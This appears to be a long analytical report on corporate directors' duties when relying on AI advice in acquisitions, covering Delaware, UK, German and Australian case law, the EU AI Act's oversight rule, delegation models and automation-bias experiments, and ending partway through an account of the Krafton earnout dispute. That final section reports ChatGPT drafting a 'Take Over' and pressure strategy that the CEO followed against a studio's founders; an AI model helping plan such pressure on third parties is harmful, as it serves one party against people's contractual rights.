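Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. Nobody alleged fraud or self-dealing, and the price was $17 a share above the market price. The trial court found for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed. Directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", and Horsey held that this board had been grossly negligent. It had not found out about Van Gorkom's role in setting the price, did not know what the company was worth, and had approved the sale in two hours without notice or an emergency. The premium could not make up for the board's lack of information, because the directors themselves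 believed that the market undervalued the shares.

The directors also argued that they had relied on their officers under section 141(e). Horsey held that neither officer had given them a report under that section. A report has to be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing, and Romans's study was about financing rather than value.

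Both objections could apply to AI. A finance chief who presents an AI-written valuation without understanding how the system reached the price is in much the same position as Van Gorkom. If a chatbot is asked for reasons in favour of a deal, its answer is more like Romans's study, because it addresses a different question from the one the board has to decide.

The decision was controversial, and the judges had split three to two. *Smith v. Van Gorkom 15th Anniversary* quotes one critic who called it "surely one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". The law professor Stephen Bainbridge considers it arguably the most important corporate law decision of the twentieth century, in an overview that appears in the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008).

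*Van Gorkom* is also unusual. H2O's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, part of an online casebook, describes it as one of only a few cases in which the court found a breach of the duty of care. The State of Delaware says on its company law website that courts intervene only when directors have "drastically departed" from what a careful person in their position would do. A company can also use its charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. *Van Gorkom* is therefore a better guide to what courts expect of a board than to what careless directors are likely to pay.

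### What an AI-written board paper would have changed

An AI system could have given Trans Union's directors a full board paper by Saturday noon. The paper would have addressed some of the failings the court identified and made others harder to see.

| Failing at Trans Union | Likely effect of an AI-written board paper |
|---|---|
| The directors had no documents and had not read the agreement | Mostly cures it, although directors who read only a summary depend on its accuracy |
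| Nobody had valued the company | Cures it in form, but the valuation is only as good as the forecasts behind it |
| The chief executive had picked the price from what a buyer could borrow | Hides it, if he gives the system $55 as a starting point |
| The board did not learn how strongly senior managers objected | Hides it, unless somebody tells the system about the objections |
| No director questioned the finance chief about his study | Could help by suggesting questions, or hurt by making them seem unnecessary |
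| The board decided in two hours, without notice | Does not cure it, but makes the decision look better prepared |

The directors would have understood the agreement much better but might have known no more about the price. A shareholder would also have found it harder to prove gross negligence. A long board paper used to be some evidence of care because people had to spend days preparing it. It is weaker evidence when a machine can write one in minutes, and courts that look for documents may need to ask more about how they were prepared.

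Directors can find out much of what such a paper doesn't show by asking who first suggested the price and what instructions the AI was given. Horsey thought that questioning Romans would have revealed that his figures were preliminary and that senior management considered the offer inadequate. AI might help directors prepare such questions. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares company law in several common-law countries, notes that directors already use AI to draft challenging questions for board meetings. If directors don't ask, a court might ask later, since a chief executive's chatbot conversations can become evidence, as they did in the Delaware case *Fortis v. Krafton*.

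### How complete the agreement must be

A board may know a lot about a deal and still approve a document with important parts missing. In January 2022, Activision's board approved a draft agreement to sell the company to Microsoft. According to *Practice Points in Response to Activision*, by the lawyers Weinstein, Richter and de Wied, the draft used a code name for the target and left the price blank. It also lacked the surviving company's charter and any limit on the dividends Activision could pay before closing. Such gaps were common, partly because companies worry about leaks, and managers usually told the directors the missing details.

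In *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc* (2024), a shareholder suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that a board must approve at least an "essentially complete" version of a merger agreement. The National Law Review's *What Exactly Must Board Approve When It Approves Merger* quotes her reasoning that approval would serve little purpose if the agreement could still change in essential ways, and that directors could not declare a merger advisable without reviewing its essential terms.

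The legislature responded within months, and section 147 of the Delaware Code now allows a board to approve an agreement in "final form or in substantially final form". According to the official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), all the material terms must be in the agreement, or the directors must be able to determine them from other material they have received or from what they already know. If there is doubt whether a draft was complete enough, the board can ratify the agreement before the company files it with the state. Cleary Gottlieb's *Activision Blizzard II* (2025), a law firm's commentary, dates the change to 1 August 2024 and adds that the court later validated the Activision merger.

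Under the new rule, an AI summary could help directors meet the standard if it correctly states a material term that the draft leaves out. If the summary gets that term wrong, it would not help them meet the standard, and they might have approved different terms from those the company signed.

Section 147 does not let somebody else settle the open terms. After Activision's board had voted, its chief executive, Bobby Kotick, and a committee of three directors agreed on the dividend limit with Microsoft. In a second ruling in the case, *Sjunde AP-Fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc*, McCormick (2025) allowed a claim that this was unlawful to proceed. If a committee of directors cannot settle a material term for the board, it is hard to see how an AI agent that negotiates the last details overnight could. According to the Delaware General Assembly's synopsis, the case law against delegating too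 much authority to officers or agents also still applies. Those cases are about people and firms, but a board that let an AI system make the final decision on mergers would invite the same objection.

The second ruling also shows how shareholders can get around a charter clause that excuses carelessness by alleging disloyalty. According to the complaint, the growth scenarios in a plan approved by Activision's board implied a value of $113 to $128 a share, but Kotick and a small group of directors set a negotiating range of $90 to $105, and he agreed on $95 with Microsoft. Management then lowered its forecasts, allegedly to justify the price. The shareholder argues that Kotick rushed the sale to keep his job after a scandal over sexual harassment at the company.

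McCormick had to treat these allegations as true at this early stage, so the ruling does not establish that they are. They still illustrate a risk that boards should watch for, because an AI can rework a forecast in minutes to fit a price, and directors who see only the final version may never know there was an earlier one.

### Britain, Germany and Australia

British law states the duty to decide more directly. Under section 173 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must exercise independent judgment. Directors can take advice, and often should, but they cannot simply do what others tell them. The duty is the same whether or not the adviser is human, so a director who always votes as an AI recommends has the same problem as one who always votes as a dominant shareholder wishes.

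Section 174 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of anyone in their role, and holds them to a higher standard if their own knowledge and experience are greater. A director who used to build financial models therefore has to examine an AI's valuation more closely than a colleague who never did. The colleague still has to meet the general standard, even if inexperienced.

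Directors must also be open with one another. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a director who knows from an audit that an AI system has problems and doesn't tell the board, which then approves its wider use. Such a director may not be acting in good faith. The same reasoning could apply to a chief executive who knows that the valuation in a board paper came from an unreliable model and doesn't say so.

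German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board's members. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, only a natural person with full legal capacity can sit on the management board. Delaware also requires directors to be natural persons. Section 76 further requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility, which probably prevents it from binding itself in advance to follow an AI's recommendations, although it can ask for as many as it likes.

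In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia held that directors may rely on specialists for a great deal, but have to read the accounts themselves and notice when something conflicts with what they know about the company. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had successfully sued directors of the Centro property group for approving 2007 accounts that classified well over A$1 billion of debt as long-term although it was due within a year. The directors had relied on others to check the accounts, which managers had prepared and outside auditors had reviewed, but they knew enough about the company's debts to have questioned the figures.

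The directors also pointed to the volume of paper they had received. Middleton answered that a board can control the information it gets and can take more time if there is a lot to read. An AI summary could help, for example by pointing a director to the pages on debt. But if the summary repeated the wrong classification, a director who read nothing else would have missed the error, as Centro's directors did.

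*Healey* is a limited guide to acquisitions. Australian law specifically requires directors to approve the annual accounts, but it doesn't follow that they must read every contract in a due diligence file. Still, the case makes it risky for directors to stop reading because a specialist, human or AI, has given a clean report. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* also cites the case to support the idea that directors should acquire the skills their role demands. For a board that depends on AI analysis, those skills presumably include some understanding of how that analysis can go wrong.

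### Does the EU's human oversight rule apply?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act looks relevant. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and disregard or override the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

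These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act does not list advice about which company to buy. It lists certain uses in recruitment, education, policing, critical infrastructure and the credit scoring of individuals, and it also treats some safety components of regulated products as high-risk. The category exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and shareholders' losses from a bad acquisition don't fit easily under any of these.

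Part of an acquisition could still fall under the rule. If the buyer used AI to decide which of the target's employees to dismiss, it would probably be using a high-risk system, because the list covers decisions about ending employment. The rule would not cover the choice of target or the price. A board could adopt Article 14's requirements in its own procedures, but company law governs the decision to buy.

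### Could it be a breach not to use AI?

A duty has less practical force if courts seldom enforce it. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes litigation over the duty to act in the company's best interests as "extraordinarily rare". The tests for a breach are hard to meet, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only in limited circumstances. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions.

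The paper is about decisions to adopt AI, so its description may not fit acquisitions. Shareholders of a target have a direct grievance if the board sells too cheaply, and they sued in both *Van Gorkom* and *Activision*. When a buyer overpays, the situation is closer to the one in the paper, because the loss falls first on the company and shareholders usually have to sue on its behalf. A buyer's board is therefore less likely than a target's board to end up in court for accepting an AI's recommendation too readily.

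The paper also suggests that a board's refusal even to seek advice on how AI might transform the business could conceivably be serious enough to breach the best interests duty. If the board did not act in bad faith, however, the paper considers the duty of care a more realistic basis for a claim. This argument concerns strategy and does not extend to a duty to use AI when assessing a particular deal.

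In Delaware, the argument for a duty to use AI would rest on *Van Gorkom*'s requirement that directors obtain the material information reasonably available to them. Suppose a target has 40,000 contracts and the buyer's lawyers have time to read 500. If an AI system can search all of them in a day at modest cost, the contents of the other 39,500 have become reasonably available. A board that declined to look, and then discovered a ruinous clause in one of them, would have to justify that choice.

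A board sued for deciding without AI would probably still win today. Gross negligence is hard to prove. Horsey expressly declined to require an outside valuation or a fairness opinion from an investment bank, so a court is unlikely to require advice from a chatbot. The directors might also have had good reasons to avoid AI, such as the risk of exposing the seller's confidential documents.

Such a claim is more likely to succeed under Britain's test of reasonable care, because what is expected of a reasonably diligent director changes as tools become common. The first successful claim, if there is one, will probably involve a task like contract review, where other buyers already use AI and can measure how much it misses. A claim that directors should have asked an AI whether to buy the company would be much weaker, since nobody can yet show that directors who do so make better acquisitions.

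## Do leaders evaluate AI recommendations or merely approve them?

A vote to approve an acquisition looks the same in the minutes whether the directors tested the recommendation or simply trusted it. Courts sometimes examine how directors reached their decision, as in *Van Gorkom*, but most approvals never reach a court. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from AI systems and often reject sound advice. Approving a recommendation without checking it isn't always a failure, because checking takes effort and a good adviser is usually right.

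### Why leaders check less as advice improves

A leader with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but will often choose not to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this idea mathematically. One of its examples is a board of directors and its management, but the subordinate in the model can also stand for an AI system.

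The principal has the right to decide and wants to find the best of several projects. She learns the facts with probability E, which depends on how hard she looks, and looking reduces her payoff by g(E). The adviser learns the facts with probability e. Her favourite project would earn her B, while the adviser's choice would earn her αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the adviser's choices serve her interests.

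With probability E, the principal knows the facts, chooses for herself and earns B. With probability (1 − E)e, only the adviser knows the facts, so she accepts its proposal and earns αB on average. If neither knows, they do nothing and she earns nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

She should keep looking until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Knowing the facts earns her B, but she would have had eαB on average anyway by relying on the adviser, so the benefit of knowing is only the difference. The best level of checking satisfies:

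g′(E) = (1 − eα)B

The right-hand side shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed (higher e) or serves the principal's interests better (higher α), so checking becomes less worthwhile, even for an unbiased principal.

For example, suppose that B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, so that E = 1 − eα, and that the adviser learns the facts 95% of the time. The table compares an adviser whose choices preserve 60% of her gain with one whose choices preserve 95%. Its last row uses Aghion and Tirole's simplest case, in which α is the probability that both prefer the same project.

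| | α = 0.60 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the facts, E | 43% | 10% |
| Adviser has real authority, (1 − E)e | 54% | 86% |
| Principal's expected payoff | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Chance that she accepts a proposal she would have overruled had she known the facts | 57% | 90% |

The principal has the same formal authority in both columns. She earns more with the better adviser, although she understands far fewer of the decisions she approves. She also sees fewer unsuitable proposals, but she approves nearly all of them.

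The principal's approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully she checks proposals. With the better adviser, she overrules about one proposal in 200, whereas a principal who always knew the facts would overrule one in 20. An outsider who saw a board approve almost everything its AI system proposed could not tell whether the system was good or the board was inattentive. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect the principal to reject.

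An AI system can also produce proposals faster than a board can study them. In an extension of the model, the principal's burden depends on her total effort across all her subordinates. If she has to divide her attention among three proposals from advisers of the weaker kind, her chance of learning the facts about each one falls from 43% to 14%. She also investigates less thoroughly when a project will become obsolete sooner, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she approves it without checking. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

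The model fits AI advisers imperfectly. Close checking leads human subordinates to put less work into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled. An AI system doesn't get discouraged, so this reason for checking less closely applies only to the managers who work with the system.

The principal in the model also knows how far she can trust her adviser, whereas a company has little chance of measuring how well an AI system judges acquisitions. If the principal believes that α is 0.95 when it is really 0.60, she checks too little and her payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.61. This loss is small only because the basic model assumes that the adviser's favourite project never loses her money, but an acquisition can lose money.

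*Delegation and Verification under AI*, a more recent model, deals with individual workers who use AI. It also finds that people can rationally check less without any psychological bias, and that tiny differences in their ability to verify the output can lead to very different behaviour. What is rational for the worker can still be bad for the employer, since the worker bears the effort of checking. Directors are in a similar position because they spend their own time reading the board paper, while the shareholders bear most of the loss from a bad deal.

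### Executives, ChatGPT and Nvidia's share price

In an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, about 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

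According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while executives in the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

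The finding about accuracy is weak because everyone forecast the same price on the same date, which makes the experiment closer to one test of accuracy than to 300. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the more optimistic group would probably have looked more accurate.

The difference in optimism is better evidence, since the researchers assigned people at random. But its cause is unclear because the executives who got ChatGPT could not talk to anyone, and Çelebi describes no group that had both ChatGPT and discussion, or neither. ChatGPT may have encouraged executives to extend the rising line on the chart, or its detailed answers may have impressed them. ChatGPT may also have had little effect, and discussion may have made the other group cautious because nobody wanted to look naive in front of colleagues. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so a current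 system might give different advice.

In an acquisition, the practical concern is that an executive will consult a chatbot instead of colleagues, as the chief executive in Korn Ferry's story did. The experiment gives some reason to expect that such an executive will become more confident. It doesn't show what happens when executives consult a chatbot and then debate its answer with one another.

### How common is automation bias?

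*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. A buyer commits an error of commission when it pays too much because an AI system overvalued the target. It commits an error of omission if the system's summary of the target's contracts leaves out a ruinous clause and nobody looks for it. Errors of omission are probably harder for a board to catch, because nothing in the board paper points to the problem.

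Estimates of how often automation bias occurs vary with the people and the task studied. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them about things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work, which included all four that found no automation bias.

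*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI improved pathologists' overall performance but led to automation bias about 7% of the time. The study found no increase in the frequency of this bias under time pressure. That seems to contradict Aghion and Tirole's prediction about urgency, but the study recorded few cases of automation bias and could easily have missed an effect. Time pressure may also have made the errors worse when they occurred.

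Directors have more at stake than people doing small online tasks, so the highest estimates probably exaggerate the problem in boardrooms. But directors also differ from pathologists, who see similar slides every day. A director may never have assessed a company like the target before.

Effort matters in experiments, as it does in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. A long run of good advice is a reason to trust a system, but it also makes it more likely that people have stopped checking its advice.

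Training may help people judge how much to trust an algorithm. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But the researchers could not assign people to West Point at random, so the cadets may have differed from the public before their training.

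### When the AI system is a colleague

In the most direct test on managers, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group recruited 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance and gave them 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Everyone saw the same documents, but the researchers told some participants that an AI tool had written them, some that an AI employee called Alex-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Krass reports 813 reliable responses in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group.

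Overall, labelling the AI an "employee" rather than a "tool" made no statistically significant difference. It did affect managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of the sample. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers caught about 16% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee, rather than an AI tool, had written the documents. They were also more likely to ask somebody else to check the work.

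This result deserves caution because it appears only in a subgroup. Companies that put AI agents on their organisation charts may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers did not assign managers to them at random. Still, Wiles plausibly suggests that people feel responsible for the result when they use a tool, but expect an employee to get it right when they delegate. At the organisation of one manager in the study, which had an AI agent named Kevin, people responded to errors by asking why Kevin had made a mistake.

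Krass also reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. This is a concern for acquisitions, where a proposal passes from analysts to the finance chief, the chief executive and the board. If an extra check seems free to each of them because someone else will do it, several people can approve the proposal without anybody examining it closely.

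Some workplaces also discourage people from disagreeing with AI. Researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin found that managers penalised people for departing from AI recommendations even when those people knew better, according to TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*. Executives can more easily excuse a bad decision if they followed the system than if they overruled it. Those with this incentive may approve a deal they privately doubt, which is a different problem from failing to notice that the deal is bad.

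### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can do just as much harm. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

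The same group of people can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw AI advice without an explanation followed 69.9% of correct recommendations and overrode only 40% of wrong ones. Telling them to trust the system less would probably have led them to reject more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice.

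*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). A human made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems.

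When people outperformed the AI system on their own, giving them the final say produced better results than either achieved alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three experiments that used the same design for different tasks. Two of the experiments are shown here.

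| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust an AI system. People identifying birds could apparently tell which of the system's answers were wrong. People judging hotel reviews could not, and overruling the system made them less accurate than the system alone, though still far more accurate than they would have been without it.

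Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, using AI agents to search, read and calculate. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The two analyses share almost no studies, so this is strong evidence that the pattern wasn't specific to the older systems.

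The comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, is less certain than the comparison with people alone. It uses 171 results rather than 1,955, because few researchers tested the AI system by itself. The results also vary enormously between experiments, so an average of −0.35 can't predict what would happen in a particular boardroom. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, although a second AI agent checked more.

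The findings undermine the common assumption that a human check can only make a recommendation safer. If directors are less reliable than the system on a question and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, their interventions may do more harm than good. The findings do not show that companies should let AI systems approve acquisitions. Nobody has tested AI alone on real deals, and the experiments scored decisions by measures such as accuracy, which leave out the need for someone to answer for the result.

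The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task than when they worked on the same parts. This finding is exploratory, because these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. But it fits the hotel and bird results, since dividing the work lets each side do what it does best.

### Do explanations improve the check?

Most experiments suggest that when an AI system explains its recommendations, people agree with it more often but don't get much better at telling when they should. Requiring explanations would let directors judge the reasons for a recommendation, but it may not prevent blind approval.

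*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task similar to screening acquisition targets. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the choice the AI recommended than those without it, especially when the AI recommended rejection.

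Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions further. An earlier version of the study had a more optimistic title, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025). *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the latest version, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because the rationales discouraged evaluators from overriding the AI when it was wrong. Evaluators who saw rationales therefore rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

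The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knew which proposals would succeed. The mechanism is still a concern for companies that use AI to screen acquisition targets. A fluent argument against an unusual target could get it dropped from the list before the board hears of it.

In another experiment, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy. The participants came from an online recruitment platform,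 so the survey's warning about people with no stake applies here too.

Explanations can also prompt people to overrule an AI system for the wrong reasons. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which an AI system read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than others. Directors could react the same way to an explanation that mentions something they distrust, such as a forecast based on social media, even if the recommendation is sound.

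Other results are more favourable to explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). People overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), but that difference could be due to chance. The newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, whereas their 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

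These findings are easier to reconcile if explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with the AI system. More agreement improves the average result when the system is usually right, even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes, but does harm when the system is often wrong. The paper on modalities warns against reading its result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct from incorrect advice.

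The content of an explanation may also matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies. A director can check an AI system's claim about a contract by reading the clause it cites, but no source can yet confirm a forecast that sales will grow by 12% a year.

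### When a veto adds value

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who learns the facts never makes a mistake. Real directors can study a deal carefully and still block a good one. Whether their review is worth having therefore depends on the good deals it stops as well as the bad ones. Review pays if:

bad deals × share caught × loss > good deals × share blocked × gain + cost of review

Suppose an AI system recommends 100 deals. Each bad deal would lose $50 million, each good one would gain $40 million, and the board mistakenly blocks 15% of the good ones. These numbers are hypothetical.

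| Bad deals | Share of bad deals caught | Losses avoided | Gains given up | Net, before the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Half | $750m | $420m | +$330m |
| 30 | A fifth | $300m | $420m | −$120m |
| 10 | Half | $250m | $540m | −$290m |
| 10 | All | $500m | $540m | −$40m |

With 30 bad deals, a board that catches half of them adds $330 million, so the review is worth having if it costs less than $3.3 million per deal. If the board catches only a fifth, the company would do better to accept every recommendation. With 10 bad deals, even a board that catches all of them loses the company money, because it also blocks 13 or 14 good ones.

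The value of board review depends on how much more likely the board is to block a bad deal than a good one. If 30 of every 100 recommended deals are bad, the board has to be about 1.9 times as likely to block a bad deal as a good one to break even before costs. If only 10 are bad, it has to be 7.2 times as likely. When the adviser is better, the board therefore has to distinguish good deals from bad more accurately to justify overruling it, but has less reason to do the work this requires.

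The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* would have fallen short of even the lower figure. Without explanations, they rejected 40% of wrong advice and 30.1% of correct advice, a ratio of about 1.3. With explanations, the ratio was about 1.5. If a board had the same error rates as the participants without explanations, its vetoes would cost the company about $240 million in the example with 30 bad deals. Those participants weren't directors reviewing acquisitions, so their results don't show how boards perform. But a board that thinks it does much better should have some evidence, and few boards can, because nobody learns how the blocked deals would have turned out.

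Review is more worthwhile when some bad deals would lose far more than others. Suppose that one of the 10 bad deals would lose $1 billion instead of $50 million. Hewlett-Packard's write-down on Autonomy was several times larger than $1 billion. A board with an even chance of catching each bad deal would then avoid $725 million of losses on average, and come out $185 million ahead despite blocking 15% of the good deals. A veto is therefore easiest to justify on deals big enough to damage the company, even if the adviser is very good.

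Directors can also do more than approve or block a deal. If they find a problem, they can ask for a lower price, as Verizon did with Yahoo, or send the proposal back for more work. Either response may remove much of the loss from a bad deal while keeping some of the gain from a good one. Review can also improve proposals before they reach the board, because managers who expect hard questions have a reason to test the AI system's assumptions themselves. The formula omits this benefit, which disappears once managers learn that directors don't ask such questions.

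## What happened when a chief executive followed a chatbot's plan?

Experiments on AI advice rarely put the participants' own jobs or reputations at risk. The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, asked a chatbot about a payment of up to $250 million, followed much of its advice, and later had to explain his actions in court. Most of what the public knows about this comes from Vice Chancellor Lori Will's (2026) judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* after a three-day trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The dispute was about who had the right to run a company that Krafton had already bought.

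### What Krafton bought

In October 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. Conditional payments like this, called earnouts, help buyers and sellers agree on a price when they disagree about a company's prospects.

This earnout was unusually steep. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, with the payment capped once revenue reached about $150 million. Only the studio's best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025 counted, although the sellers could extend the deadline by six months. Because each extra dollar of revenue in that range would cost Krafton more than it brought in, Krafton stood to gain if a successful game came out too late to count.

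The sellers protected themselves against this in the contract. Three "key employees" would keep operational control of the studio, including the right to decide when to launch its games, as long as at least one of them still worked there. They were the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and Ted Gill, who ran the business side and later became the studio's chief executive. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, which the contract limited to serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty. As the sole owner, Krafton still chose the studio's board, and it had to consent to certain steps, such as taking on debt.

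### From the forecast to the dismissals

By the spring of 2025, the studio was planning to release *Subnautica 2* on 14 August in early access, where players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton's analysis valued the studio at only about $93.5 million.

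Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and thought Krafton had overpaid. He feared paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". On 20 May he told Cleveland that the payment could greatly reduce the studio's book value, and that he would be accountable for it. At a review meeting a week later, some Krafton executives said the game was not ready, but Krafton's creative director thought it better to go ahead that year. Thiago Oliveira, who worked with the studio on Krafton's behalf, told a colleague he was starting to think people were "trying to create excuses" not to pay.

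Kim began to consider dismissing the three. Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, told him that the game was not in such bad shape, so its readiness could be debated in a lawsuit. On 2 June she warned that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed them with cause. She said it would gain little except the satisfaction of punishing them, and would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Park was not writing as a lawyer, although 404 Media's headline, *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract, Ignores His Lawyers*, implies that this advice came from lawyers. The judgment doesn't report what Krafton's legal department told Kim.

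After a warning from a senior colleague, Kim asked ChatGPT, which similarly answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He passed this on to Park and complained that under this contract "we can only be dragged around". Moments later, Park sent him the contract's clause on operational control.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. When he asked what Krafton should do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, the head of strategy and operations. Kim had stopped asking whether Krafton could avoid the payment and started asking how to put pressure on the studio, so ChatGPT's change from a warning to a plan was not necessarily sycophancy.

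Vice Chancellor Will found that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month. The judgment links the first three recommendations in the table to specific actions. The last two rows compare the advice with events described elsewhere in the judgment.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Speak publicly about quality and fans' trust before the dispute looks like a large corporation against a small studio | On 12 June, posted a message on the studio's own websites saying that it had asked the founders to lead the sequel, and falsely adding that they were considering it |
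| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Locked the studio out of publishing on Steam, its largest store for PC games, so that it could not release the sequel |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | On 10 June, sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |
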